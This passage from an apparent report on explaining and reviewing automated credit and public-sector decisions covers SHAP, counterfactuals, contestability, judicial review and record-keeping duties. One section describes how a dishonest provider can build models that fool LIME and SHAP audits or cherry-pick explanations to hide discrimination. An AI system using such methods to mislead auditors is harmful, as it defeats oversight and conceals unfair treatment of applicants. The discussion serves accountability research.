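The change in the pass mark is even harder to detect. SHAP would have given the same values, −5 and −15, under the old pass mark of 50, when the applicant would have got the loan. The counterfactuals and the anchor depend on the pass mark, but only on the current one. Varying the inputs to today's model cannot show that the lender used a different pass mark last month, or that nobody tested the change.

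### What an explanation rules out

With a complicated model, even a correctly computed explanation may give its recipient very little information. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define when an explanation is informative. Their definition starts from what the recipient already knows about the type of model, for example that it is a straight-line formula. Learning the score lets the recipient discard every model of that type that would have produced a different score. The explanation then lets them discard the remaining models that would have produced a different explanation.

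An explanation is informative if this last step narrows down how the model might treat other cases. More exactly, on a large enough random sample of cases, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out at least one pattern of outputs that was possible before. Günther and colleagues consider this low bar necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient.

SHAP easily meets this standard for the invented lender. Suppose the applicant knows that the formula is linear and knows the two averages. An income €10,000 below average lowered the score by 5 points, so each €1,000 of income adds 0.5 points. Having 1.5 more missed payments than average lowered the score by 15 points, so each missed payment subtracts 10. From these figures and the score of 50, the applicant can work out the entire formula.

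Suppose instead that the model could be a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs) of any depth. The applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for people who share at least one exact input value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can isolate each person in a sample and give them any score while leaving the applicant's SHAP values unchanged. Two models could therefore give this applicant the same score and explanation but give everyone else in the sample different scores.

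Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods, including gradients, the slopes that LIME roughly estimates:

| Method | Uninformative | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | If the slope can change arbitrarily fast | If the slope is limited and changes gradually |
| SHAP | For trees of any depth | For trees of limited depth |
| Anchors | For trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | For trees of limited depth, or if the rule has no exceptions |
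| Counterfactuals | For trees of any depth and for continuous functions, if a closer counterfactual may exist | For trees of limited depth, or if the counterfactual is the closest possible |

The closest counterfactual is informative because everyone nearer to the applicant than that counterfactual must get the same decision as the applicant. In practice, programs search for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them, even when the provider means well and computes each one exactly.

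The results apply only to data in tables. They treat an explanation as uninformative unless it lets the recipient exclude some models with certainty, even if it makes some models much less likely. The proofs also assume inputs that vary continuously, as income roughly does. The SHAP proof therefore doesn't carry over directly to inputs such as the number of missed payments, where many applicants have the same value.

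More importantly, a counterfactual still gives the model's decision in one other case, and sometimes that is the only case that matters. If an applicant's file should have shown one missed payment, and the lender says that the applicant would have passed with one, the applicant needs to know nothing more about the model for this dispute. That is true even if the answer doesn't show how the model treats anyone else. The mathematics undermines general conclusions drawn from an explanation, but not its use in answering a specific question about a corrected file.

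### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine what an applicant would have to show before a lender ought to reverse its decision. They hold lenders to their own aims, such as lending to people who will repay. They also treat the pass mark as the lender's statement of how much risk it accepts. This gives four levels of error, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

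| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not fit the facts: the lender refused someone who would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one that the applicant's true data warrant | Incorrect data, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
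| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about the applicant or someone similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for the applicant or someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Explanations reach only the lower two levels, and even then the applicant has to combine them with an intuition about how lending should work. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deep decision tree on a standard research dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. The tree rejected a person who had requested 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. According to LIME, too, asking for more money improved this person's chances. Most people would expect the opposite, so something is wrong with the model.

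That doesn't make the refusal wrong, since the mistake could be the approval at 1,382. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general point with an invented example. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true chance of repaying is at least 0.5, but its faulty model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone at 0.2 is refused and learns from a counterfactual that a very similar person, at 0.26, would have been approved. If the refused person complains, the complaint points to a real fault in the model, but the person at 0.26 should have been refused as well.

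LIME provides weaker evidence because it explains the model's estimates rather than its decisions. In the same invented case, the model's estimate for someone at 0.6 falls as their true chance of repaying rises. LIME would detect this, but the model's decisions about that person and everyone within 0.1 of them are correct.

The intuition may also be mistaken. People expect a higher income to help an applicant, but a very high income can go with irregular self-employment. They expect similar people to get the same result, but a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old. And since nearly every predictive model makes some mistakes, proof of a mistake in a similar case gives a lender little reason to reverse a particular refusal.

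### Three kinds of evidence for reversal

Incorrect data are the most straightforward ground for challenging a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of redundant entries in a credit history, which is the invented applicant's problem. The applicant has to prove that the true count is one and show that the model would then approve the loan. The lender could then dispute the challenge only by doubting its own model. To do this, the applicant needs to see the data the lender used and to run the model on corrected values, which the paper calls "what-if" access.

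The second kind of evidence is disagreement among models that are about equally accurate overall. These models can disagree about individuals because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose a lender trains 100 of them, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

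This disagreement is good evidence that the case is doubtful, but weaker evidence that the refusal was wrong. If refusal is the right answer, the 30 models that would have approved are mistaken. Freiesleben and colleagues list disagreement among the grounds for reversal, but on its own it is a better reason to have a person review the decision than to reverse it.

The last kind is evidence that the model did not use. A student whose essay a detection program flags as cheating might produce dated drafts, and Mary Louis had her landlord references. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker makes no more mistakes on average, and possibly fewer, when it takes additional evidence into account. But real lenders have no model for how much a landlord's reference should add to a score, so the two sides have to negotiate. That requires someone at the company with the authority to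 change the result, and Metropolitan said that it could not change Louis's.

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, since lenders would have to train extra models, answer more correspondence and perhaps expose commercial secrets. But they argue that the right to contest means little without such evidence, and that a decision-maker who cannot provide it perhaps should not automate the decision. They also say that the GDPR arguably already grants access to this evidence, though the Court of Justice has not interpreted it that broadly.

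The framework of Freiesleben and colleagues would get the invented applicant the loan, but it would not help anyone challenge the pass mark. It treats the level of risk as the lender's choice, so raising the mark from 50 to 60 is not an error it covers. Someone could still object that the new mark is unfair or that the lender adopted it carelessly. The researchers recognise such ethical objections but set them aside. An applicant who wanted to raise one would first have to find out that the mark had changed.

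### A lower bar for starting a review

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, by Alice Huang and Thomas Grote, is somewhat more favorable to explanations, partly because it requires them to provide only enough evidence to start a review, not enough to overturn the decision. A complaint that exposes an error close to the applicant's case, like the complaint about the German loan, could plausibly meet that standard.

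They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues mostly leave out. If a rejected job applicant learns that they would have got an interview had they been white, that counterfactual may be enough on its own to challenge the decision. The applicant doesn't need to show that the employer misjudged their ability, because the decision should not have depended on race at all.

The applicant still has to receive that particular counterfactual. Being white or being a man might not have helped on its own, even if being a white man would have. To rule out discrimination, someone has to check every combination of characteristics, and ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,023 of them. A counterfactual may also be useful to one person and useless to another. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests that employers used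 to screen applicants. A counterfactual about the test score would have helped, but Behm also needed past job reports showing that the disorder had not affected his work, and another applicant with the same score might have no such reports.

Huang and Grote agree with Freiesleben and colleagues about mistaken records. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it happened to concern that ratio, but showing Aisha her record would always expose it.

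### Picking the convenient explanation

A lender that wants to avoid a dispute can give only the counterfactual about income, and the Court of Justice's suggestion about varied data may not rule this out. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes such selective disclosure as a form of manipulation that is possible whenever a decision has more than one valid counterfactual.

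The lender also has choices with SHAP, because the result depends on the comparison group. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with self-employed customers, who on average earn €80,000, have 1.5 missed payments and score 75. The formula, the applicant and the applicant's score are unchanged, but income now accounts for −20 points and missed payments for only −5, so the applicant has much less reason to check the payment history.

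Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues warned about both problems in *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). In an adversarial context, the two sides have opposing interests, as a lender and a refused applicant often do. Günther and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that explanations depend heavily on technical settings and fail to serve their purpose in many legal settings.

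A dishonest provider can build a model that hides what it does from explanation methods. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 against LIME and SHAP, which test a model on invented cases, many of them unlike any real person. Their model discriminated on realistic data but not on the invented cases. According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the attack worked on models predicting income and reoffending, with little loss of accuracy. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicated it with models that relied entirely on a protected characteristic, while the explanations pointed to irrelevant inputs.

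Later research has not removed the danger. The fairness review cites a 2022 proof that, even when a model's predictions are public, a provider can make an unfair model look fair to an auditor who relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. It also cites 2023 work showing that detecting such deception is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so there is probably no efficient way to do it in every case. Researchers have developed detection methods, but the cherry-picking paper notes that they cannot eliminate the problem in general. An auditor who suspects deception therefore needs access to the model itself.

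### Do people notice errors?

Even a good explanation is useful only if people read it and draw the right conclusions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a study of people making decisions with advice from an AI system. The researchers had assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but found that they did not.

Explanations can also make people too trusting. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. Those who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was incorrect.

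Newer results are mixed. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deception, but added little to their unaided performance when they judged whether a text was positive or negative. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants assessed claims with help from an AI system. They reported using its explanations 55.5% of the time when the system was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. Some said that reading the explanations had helped them spot errors in the system's logic, but these self-reports don't establish how many errors they caught.

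*Explanation Navigator* (2026) comes closer to the situation of a refused applicant. In interviews, participants saw several explanations of an AI system's score for an applicant called Alex. They had to say what Alex could change to reach a score of 50 and predict another applicant's score from Alex's explanations alone. Participants drew conclusions that the explanations did not support. Günther and colleagues' theorems show that this is risky because, with a complicated model, the explanations for one person may give no reliable information about the next.

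Most of this research concerns people who receive advice from an AI system and decide whether to follow it. A refused applicant has a stronger motive to look for mistakes and knows their own history better than any participant in an experiment, but usually can't see the data behind the decision. The studies are therefore a reason to doubt that a loan officer will catch errors by reading explanations, but weaker evidence of how often applicants would find mistakes in their own cases.

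### Scoring the methods against the law

Lawyers and computer scientists have studied whether these methods could satisfy legal duties. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanations from data protection, product safety and liability law, and from the duties of company directors and others who act on someone else's behalf. They found that the requirements differ by field and that no current method is fully satisfactory. The main shortcomings were insufficient correctness (often called fidelity) and the lack of estimates of how far to trust an explanation.

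Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on qualities such as faithfulness to the model, stability and brevity, and weighted the ratings by what they took each article of the AI Act to require. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1, followed by anchors with 0.68. LIME would get 0.40 by the same formula, because small random differences in its sampling can change the result and it is easy to manipulate.

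The scores are less precise than they look. Sovrano and colleagues obtained their first estimates from ChatGPT and revised every one after reviewing the literature. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance. SHAP's top scores for faithfulness do not contradict Günther and colleagues' negative result, because a summary can be perfectly accurate and still reveal nothing about other cases. None of the ten methods can explain the system's role, as Article 86 also requires, because they examine only the model.

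Lawyers may also find the output unfamiliar. Górski describes research in which lawyers, who were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument, received texts that highlighted the passages an AI system had relied on. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), a study that asked legal experts about explanation methods under the GDPR, lists whether a person can contest the explanation itself among the legal issues for further discussion. If a lender and an applicant's expert computed different SHAP values, a court would need some way to choose between them.

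### The case for explanations and for simpler models

Explanation methods have other uses. A developer can use SHAP to find that a model relies on a meaningless input, and a misleading result does little harm because the developer can investigate further. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want researchers to stop relying on post-hoc explanations to win users' trust, but accept that the tools help with debugging. Counterfactuals can also help people plan their next application, although the invented applicant's plan would fail if the lender raised its pass mark again.

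Lenders could also make explanations more reliable by adding information about the model. According to Günther and colleagues, SHAP values become informative if the recipient knows that the model is a tree of limited depth. A counterfactual becomes informative if the recipient knows both the model's score for it and how fast the model's output can change. Applicants would have to trust the lender about this information, but a regulator with access to the model could verify it.

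The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed a more radical solution in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), which is to use models that are simple enough to read. Nobody then needs a second method to approximate the model, and a dishonest provider has no gap between model and explanation to exploit. Afroogh and colleagues raise a related problem with explanations that use a simpler model to imitate a complex one. If the imitation were perfect, the lender could use the simpler model instead. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in places, and the recipient may not know where.

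On the German loan data, a tree limited to three levels of questions was right 73% of the time and the deep tree only 68%, which counts against the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. The evidence is weak, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately let the deep tree grow without limits as an example of an overcomplicated model. Neither tree was much use, since approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time. A lender could fairly ask for a comparison, on its own data, with the best complex model available.

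A readable model still cannot check its own inputs, and the invented lender's one-line formula counted the same missed payment twice.

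## What is reviewability, and what must be recorded?

In judicial review, English courts examine whether a public body made a decision lawfully, and they have long done so without knowing what went on in the official's mind. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, considered how courts could apply the principles of judicial review to automated decisions. Most of these principles concern the steps that led to a decision, so a court can often apply them without an explanation of the model. Reviewability grew out of this work, and Cobbe, Lee and Singh later extended it to private organisations.

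### Reviewing a decision without explaining the model

The law professor Rebecca Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022), compares the court to a referee, who steps in when a player breaks a rule but doesn't decide who ought to win. If a council uses a machine-learning tool to rank applicants for social housing, several of the rules that courts enforce apply.

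The council must make the decision itself, although it may take advice. Cobbe cites two 1920s cases about cinema licences. In one, the court held that a council had unlawfully handed its decision to the British Board of Film Censors by banning every film the board had not certified. In the other, the council had kept the power to allow an uncertified film, and the court accepted the licence condition. A housing officer who cannot depart from the tool's ranking is in much the same position as the first council. To check this, a court needs the officer's instructions and a record of how often officers have departed from the ranking. The record matters because officers may have the power to overrule the tool but not use it. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, warn that people tend to trust a machine's output too much.

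The council must also consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and get its facts right. According to Cobbe and colleagues, a reviewer can check this by looking at which factors the designer chose, what data the developers used to train the tool, what the council entered for this applicant, and what output the officer relied on. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the tool combined the factors.

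The council also may not apply a policy so rigidly that it ignores an unusual case. Williams points out that a tool that considers hundreds of facts about each applicant still only predicts which category a person belongs to, though it may seem to treat everyone individually. Doctors usually add a second check. Before prescribing the cancer drug vemurafenib, for example, they test whether the patient's tumour has the mutation that the drug targets. The council's procedures will show whether it has a similar check.

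Scholars agree less about the rule against bias. Cobbe and colleagues include it among the principles that reviewers can apply to automated decisions. Williams doubts that it will help much, because bias in administrative law mostly means a vested interest, such as owning shares in a company that would profit from the decision. A model that ranks women too low has no such interest, so discrimination law fits the problem better. The bias rule could still apply to an official who bought the tool from a relative's firm, and procurement records would show that.

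### When must an authority give reasons?

English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in 2017, in a case about a large housing development in Dover, but added that fairness sometimes requires reasons. It relied on an earlier case in which the Home Secretary had set a life prisoner's minimum term. The prisoner knew only the facts of the crime and the length of the term, so he had virtually no way to tell whether the decision had gone wrong. English courts therefore require reasons largely so that people can detect errors and challenge them.

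Existing records can serve the same purpose. When a planning committee follows its officers' report, a court can usually infer the committee's reasons from the report, so it need not write anything more. The Dover councillors had gone against their officers' advice, so nobody could work out the councillors' reasons from the papers.

The EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights place a general duty on EU institutions to state reasons. As Brandes notes, the Court of Justice expects the statement to set out the institution's reasoning clearly. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, a study of how this duty works when EU bodies rely on AI, considers the duty a useful starting point and examines what data protection law and the AI Act could add.

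It is unclear what would count as a reason for a model's output. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025), an article on Yee-Fui Ng's book about automated government decisions, leaves open whether source code and training data could satisfy a duty to give reasons. They could hardly do so for the invented lender's pass mark, because the code contains the number 60 but no reason for it.

A US court judges a federal agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. This rule comes from two Supreme Court decisions in the 1940s, both called *SEC v. Chenery*. The Court applied it in 2020 to the government's attempt to end DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children.

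Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, had ended the programme in September 2017 on the sole ground that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in that explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, added several policy reasons. The Supreme Court refused to consider them. An agency may elaborate on its original reasons or take a new decision for new reasons, but it may not use new reasons to defend the old decision. Otherwise, the Court held, people could not respond to the real grounds in time, and litigants would have to contest reasons that kept changing.

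Suppose a complaint prompts the invented lender to test its pass mark for the first time, and the results support a pass mark of 60. A US agency in this position could not use the test to defend its earlier refusals. That rule doesn't bind private lenders, but it shows why a record needs a reliable date. Brandes points out that a record written afterwards may be accurate, but its reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

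### Earlier calls to look beyond the model

Other researchers had reached similar conclusions without starting from administrative law. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2016 that an algorithmic system consists of people as well as code, and that we should hold it accountable by "looking across" it instead of trying to see inside.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas proposed that developers document the choices they make when building a model. Even a model that anyone can read may rely on a pattern that makes no sense to anyone. To judge whether relying on that pattern is acceptable, people need to know why the developers built the model as they did.

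The computer scientist Joshua Kroll describes traceability as connecting records of how people built a system and what it did to the goals of those who govern it. To trace the invented lender's pass mark of 60, an investigator would start from a refusal, identify the software version that produced it, find the change that introduced the mark, and establish who approved that change and why. Singh, Cobbe and Chris Norval developed the idea of decision provenance, which applies the same approach to data by recording how they move between systems. For the duplicate payment, these records would show which system first held two entries instead of one.

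### Four stages and twelve steps

Cobbe and colleagues combine these ideas in a framework with four stages and twelve steps. They distinguish three kinds of actor: managers, who decide to use a system and set its requirements; developers, who build it; and users, who make decisions with it.

| Stage and main actors | Step | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning (managers) | Problem definition | The system's aim, scope and justification; the process it replaces; minutes of relevant meetings |
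| | Impact assessment | Risks found, measures taken in response, who carried out the assessment, and plans to repeat it |
| | Procurement | Contracts, specifications, acceptance tests, checks on the supplier, and rights to audit it |
| Model building (developers, with managers' approval) | Data collection | Where the data came from, whom they cover, and which alternatives the collectors rejected |
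| | Pre-processing | How developers handled missing data, labelled cases and chose inputs |
| | Training | Methods tried and abandoned, settings, and the weights of the inputs |
| | Testing | Results for accuracy, fairness and security, and the definition of success |
| Decision-making (managers and users, with developers mainly for deployment) | Deployment | Operating procedures, staff training, maintenance, and protection of the logs |
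| | Use | Inputs, outputs, software version, time, what the user saw, and what the user did |
| | Consequences | How the organisation communicated and carried out the decision, and later checks on past decisions |
| Investigation (mainly managers) | Audit | The reason for the audit, its method and findings, and any repairs |
| | Disclosure | What the organisation released, to whom, when and on what basis |

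An organisation doesn't have to take the steps in this order, and not every step will apply to every system. At each step, it can set limits on the system, keep records, check whether the system stayed within the limits, and revise the system if necessary. The organisation may therefore return to problem definition after a bad audit result.

Earlier accounts of machine learning also divided the work into steps, but typically started with the data and stopped at deployment. The table's main additions are its first and last stages, which cover the decision to use a system at all. That decision may matter more than any choice the developers make later. If the invented lender bought its scoring formula to save staff time, a regulator may want to know whether anyone considered what the lender would lose by having fewer people read the files.

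Model building involves many choices that look technical but depend on values. Developers who want to predict whether a student will succeed may use school grades as a stand-in for success. Someone should record that choice, because a person reviewing the finished model would see only the grades.

The definition of fairness is another such choice. Cobbe and colleagues cite the dispute about a US tool that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had classified black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at about the same rate. Both statements were correct, but they relied on definitions of fairness that are mathematically incompatible. A test report that only described the tool as fair would conceal this disagreement,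 so a useful record would include the definition the developers chose and their reasons.

While a system is in use, the organisation should record what actually happens. A staff manual may require loan officers to read the whole file before accepting a score. If the log shows that they usually accept the score within five seconds, the manual is poor evidence of how the lender makes decisions.

In 2020, Cobbe and colleagues presented reviewability as an alternative to explanation, but their later table of steps lists explanations among the things an organisation may record when it uses a model. The lender could store the SHAP values for each refusal alongside the inputs and the score. It could also use existing document types, such as datasheets, which describe a dataset, and model cards, which describe a model's intended use and performance.

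### Why not record everything?

Cobbe and colleagues want records to provide information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. An organisation that stored every available detail would therefore not meet the standard. All four criteria depend on who is likely to ask for an account.

Information is relevant if it concerns something for which a particular actor must answer to a particular forum. A court deciding who is liable for the duplicate payment needs the contract between the lender and the credit bureau, but the applicant would have little use for it.

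Accurate information has to be complete and representative as well as correct. Partial records may lead an investigator to blame the wrong party. If the lender keeps its own payment file but no record of how the data arrived, the investigator may assume that the bureau sent the same entry twice.

Proportionate records contain only as much detail as is needed to answer the likely questions. The lender should keep the inputs and the pass mark for every refusal, but it probably doesn't need a video of the loan officer's screen. Information is comprehensible only if the forum receiving it can understand it, so a tribunal may need a short chronology instead of a million log entries.

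Recording everything tends to fail the last two tests. Storage costs money, and the important entries become hard to find, a problem that Cynthia Stohl and colleagues called the transparency paradox. Detailed files on people's debts are also tempting to thieves and may interest police or intelligence agencies. The records can still have gaps, because software automatically logs its own operations but not a conversation in which two managers agree to raise the pass mark.

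The tests leave a lot to the judgement of the organisation under scrutiny. A lender may dismiss records as disproportionate because they could embarrass it, and even an honest lender has to guess years in advance what somebody will want to know. Cobbe and colleagues recognise that organisations need guidance and hope regulators will help define what reviewability means in practice.

### Following the invented lender's records

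Suppose the invented lender had kept such records. The log entry for the refusal would show the inputs, the score, the pass mark and the version of the formula. An investigator could then look up the two missed payments and find that both entries are for the same €35 phone bill, due on 3 February.

The import log shows that a transfer of data from the credit bureau broke off halfway on 6 March, and that an employee of the lender then reloaded the whole file without deleting the entries that had already arrived. The bureau's data were correct, so the lender is responsible for the resulting duplicate.

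The same log allows the investigator to find everyone else whose payments the lender counted twice. Say that 400 later applicants each had one duplicate on file. Deleting it adds 10 points to each score, and the investigator can work out who would then have passed. The lender raised its pass mark on 1 May, so the calculation has to use the mark in force on the day of each decision:

| Date of decision | Pass mark | Applicants with a duplicate | Approved anyway | Refused because of the duplicate | Refused with or without it |
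|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March to 30 April | 50 | 150 | 110 | 25 | 15 |
| From 1 May | 60 | 250 | 140 | 70 | 40 |

In total, the lender refused 95 people a loan because of the duplicate. The investigator needs the old pass mark to identify the 25 in the first row. Without the duplicate, someone who scored 45 in April would have reached 55 and passed, but someone with the same score in May would still have failed. With a more complicated model, the investigator could not just add 10 points and would have to run the corrected data through the version of the model that made the decision. The lender would therefore have to keep its old models as well as its old data.

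The investigator then looks up the pass mark in the software's change log, which lists the developer who changed it on 1 May and a request from the head of lending. According to the minutes of a meeting on 24 April, the head of lending approved the change because the share of borrowers behind on their repayments had risen from 4% to 5% in three months. The entry for test results reads "none".

Those figures covered all borrowers, so the head of lending could not have known whether people who scored between 50 and 59 were having more trouble than others. This gives a regulator a specific weakness to investigate, although 60 may still be the right pass mark. The regulator could also compare that band with other borrowers, if the lender still has the repayment histories of people in the band who got loans before May. After that date the lender refused everyone in the band, so newer records cannot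 show how well they would have repaid.

### Records that applicants never see

The applicant might learn none of this, because the records are mainly for reviewers. Like Edwards and Veale, Cobbe and colleagues think explanations put too much of the burden on individuals. They would rather leave the work to those who oversee such systems.

That is a good reason to give a regulator access, but somebody still has to start the investigation. The prisoner who challenged the Home Secretary already had a right to go to court, but without the reasons for the decision he could not tell whether he had anything to complain about. A loan applicant refused without explanation is in a similar position, however good the lender's records are.

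In England, a public body's duty of candour requires it to give the court the relevant facts once a case is under way. *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025), an article on automated government, proposes adding audits of algorithms to that duty so that courts know more about the systems and their data. This would strengthen existing claims but do less to help people who are still deciding whether to sue.

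The disclosure step does not close the gap either, because it covers only whether organisations have a procedure for releasing records, and gives applicants no right to receive them. The lender could still find the duplicates through a routine search for identical entries, and all 95 people could then get a new decision even if none had complained. For errors that no routine search would catch, such as a payment recorded under the wrong person's name, the lender depends on the applicant, who can notice them only with some account of what the lender relied on.

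### A proper process with a wrong result

A lender can follow every procedure and still refuse someone who would have repaid. Review may also leave the decision unchanged. After the first *Chenery* case, the agency reconsidered, reached the same result on different grounds, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court.

This objection is weaker than it looks because "process" has a broad meaning. English law treats reliance on a false fact as a fault in the process, so reviewing the process would expose the duplicate. The consequences step also requires organisations to review the results of their past decisions for patterns such as discrimination.

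English courts can review outcomes to a limited extent, because they can overturn unreasonable decisions. Williams suggests they could use this power against systems that cause what they predict. For example, a tool may recommend prison for people it rates as likely to reoffend, even though prison makes reoffending more likely.

Reviewing the process is much less useful when a decision is reasonable but mistaken. If the lender had tested the new pass mark properly, a reviewer who would have preferred 55 could do little about it. Cobbe and colleagues don't ask private firms to meet the standards public law sets for officials, so any rule the lender has broken must come from elsewhere, such as consumer credit or data protection law. If no rule covers the choice of pass mark, the records will show how the lender chose it but give no one grounds to reverse the choice.

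### Questions that lead back to the model

Some legal questions may be impossible to answer without an account of the model. Williams shows this with the rule about relevant considerations. A machine-learning model relies on correlations, and the factors it uses may have no causal connection with the outcome. For example, market research found that HP Sauce was the favourite brand of people who voted for Brexit. If a public body had to take account of people's votes, its model might use sauce purchases to predict them. The predictions might be fairly accurate, but a court that expects considerations to be relevant in the ordinary sense would probably object.

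Cobbe and colleagues could answer that whoever put shopping data into the model is at fault, and that records of how the designers chose the inputs would show this. That answer works when an input is plainly irrelevant, but it is weaker for something like a postcode, which a council may need to allocate housing but which a model could also use as a stand-in for ethnicity. The list of inputs shows that the model had the postcode, but not how the model used it. Comparing results for different groups would reveal a general pattern. To find out whether the postcode decided one applicant's case, a reviewer would have to rerun that case with a different postcode or examine the model.

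Another of Williams's questions turns out to need better records instead of an explanation. Many laws give an authority a power only if some condition is met, such as a person being disabled or at risk. If a model decides whether the condition is met, a court has to judge whether the model is good enough at it. Williams gives the example of a system that has to pick out 14 suns from 23 shapes, the other nine being lightning bolts. It selects seven shapes, four of which are suns:

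| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the suns it found | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Share of the lightning bolts it rejected | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Share of its selections that were suns | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Share of all shapes it classified correctly | 10 of 23 (43%) |

The right measure depends on which mistake is worse. In cancer screening, missing a tumour is usually worse than a false alarm, so the first row matters most. A court would need the full test results and the reasons for preferring one measure, so the records of the testing step should include both. Knowing how the system recognises a sun would not help the court choose between the rows.

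The right to know the case against you is harder to satisfy with records of the process. Williams cites a judgment about prisoners in solitary confinement that required "genuine and meaningful disclosure" of the reasons. General statements about a prisoner's behaviour or risk were not enough. A prisoner confined because of a model's risk score could not answer that score by reading how the developers selected their training data. Williams therefore thinks it highly likely that public authorities could not lawfully use a very opaque model where someone's liberty is at stake. Courts may also have to decide whether an authority was entitled to choose an opaque model when a more readable one was available.

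Deeks (2019), in *Judicial Demand for Explainable AI*, argues that US judges should insist on some explanation of the algorithm when they evaluate an agency's reasons. This fits well with the *Chenery* rule, which requires an agency to defend a decision on its original grounds. If those grounds are largely a model's output, the court can hardly assess them without knowing something about how the model produced it.

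Automation can also give a court more to examine. An official applying a vague legal test may never write down the criteria, whereas a programmer has to specify them before a rules-based system can run. Even with machine learning, developers often have to label examples, and a court can inspect the labels. Williams expects judges to defer less to public bodies as a result, because choices that officials used to make implicitly will be visible.

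### What the records leave out

Cobbe and colleagues concede that their framework has limits. Records of one decision process may not capture the wider business around it or its effects on other systems, though decision provenance could help capture those effects. The records also provide little information about a company's business model, or about the power that automation gives to those who control it. Systems change, and people can disagree about what a record means. Even excellent records are of little use unless somebody has the power to act on them.

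The framework also does not specify what a record should look like. Brandes tries to fill part of this gap with a list of ten questions that the record of a single decision should answer. Someone who has only that record and the items it cites should be able to explain the result, tell what it may be relied on for, work through the decision again and challenge it. Under Cobbe and colleagues' framework, an investigator usually has to collect material from several stages, such as the invented lender's logs and minutes. A single record is easier to use, but someone has to write one for every decision.

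Software can check that such a record has all the required parts, but not that it is true. Brandes reports that a false record passes every automatic check in the proposal. If the head of lending had written the April minutes in June, after the first complaint, they could look exactly like minutes written in April. To discover this, the investigator would need something the lender could not rewrite, such as a copy an outside auditor had received in April.

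## Do record-keeping laws make organisations answerable?

Several laws already require organisations to keep some of the records that reviewability depends on. Most of these records stay inside the organisation until a regulator asks for them, so outsiders can't easily tell how well they are kept. New York City and the UK government require organisations to publish certain records, but few were published in either place at first.

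### Records under data protection law

Article 30 of the GDPR requires organisations to keep a general record of how they use personal data, including the purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, who receives the data, and roughly how long the organisation will keep the data. A regulator can demand to see this record, but the people whose data it describes have no right to see it. The invented lender's entry might state that it assesses loan applications using income and payment history from a credit bureau. This would be accurate but would not show the duplicate payment or the new pass mark.

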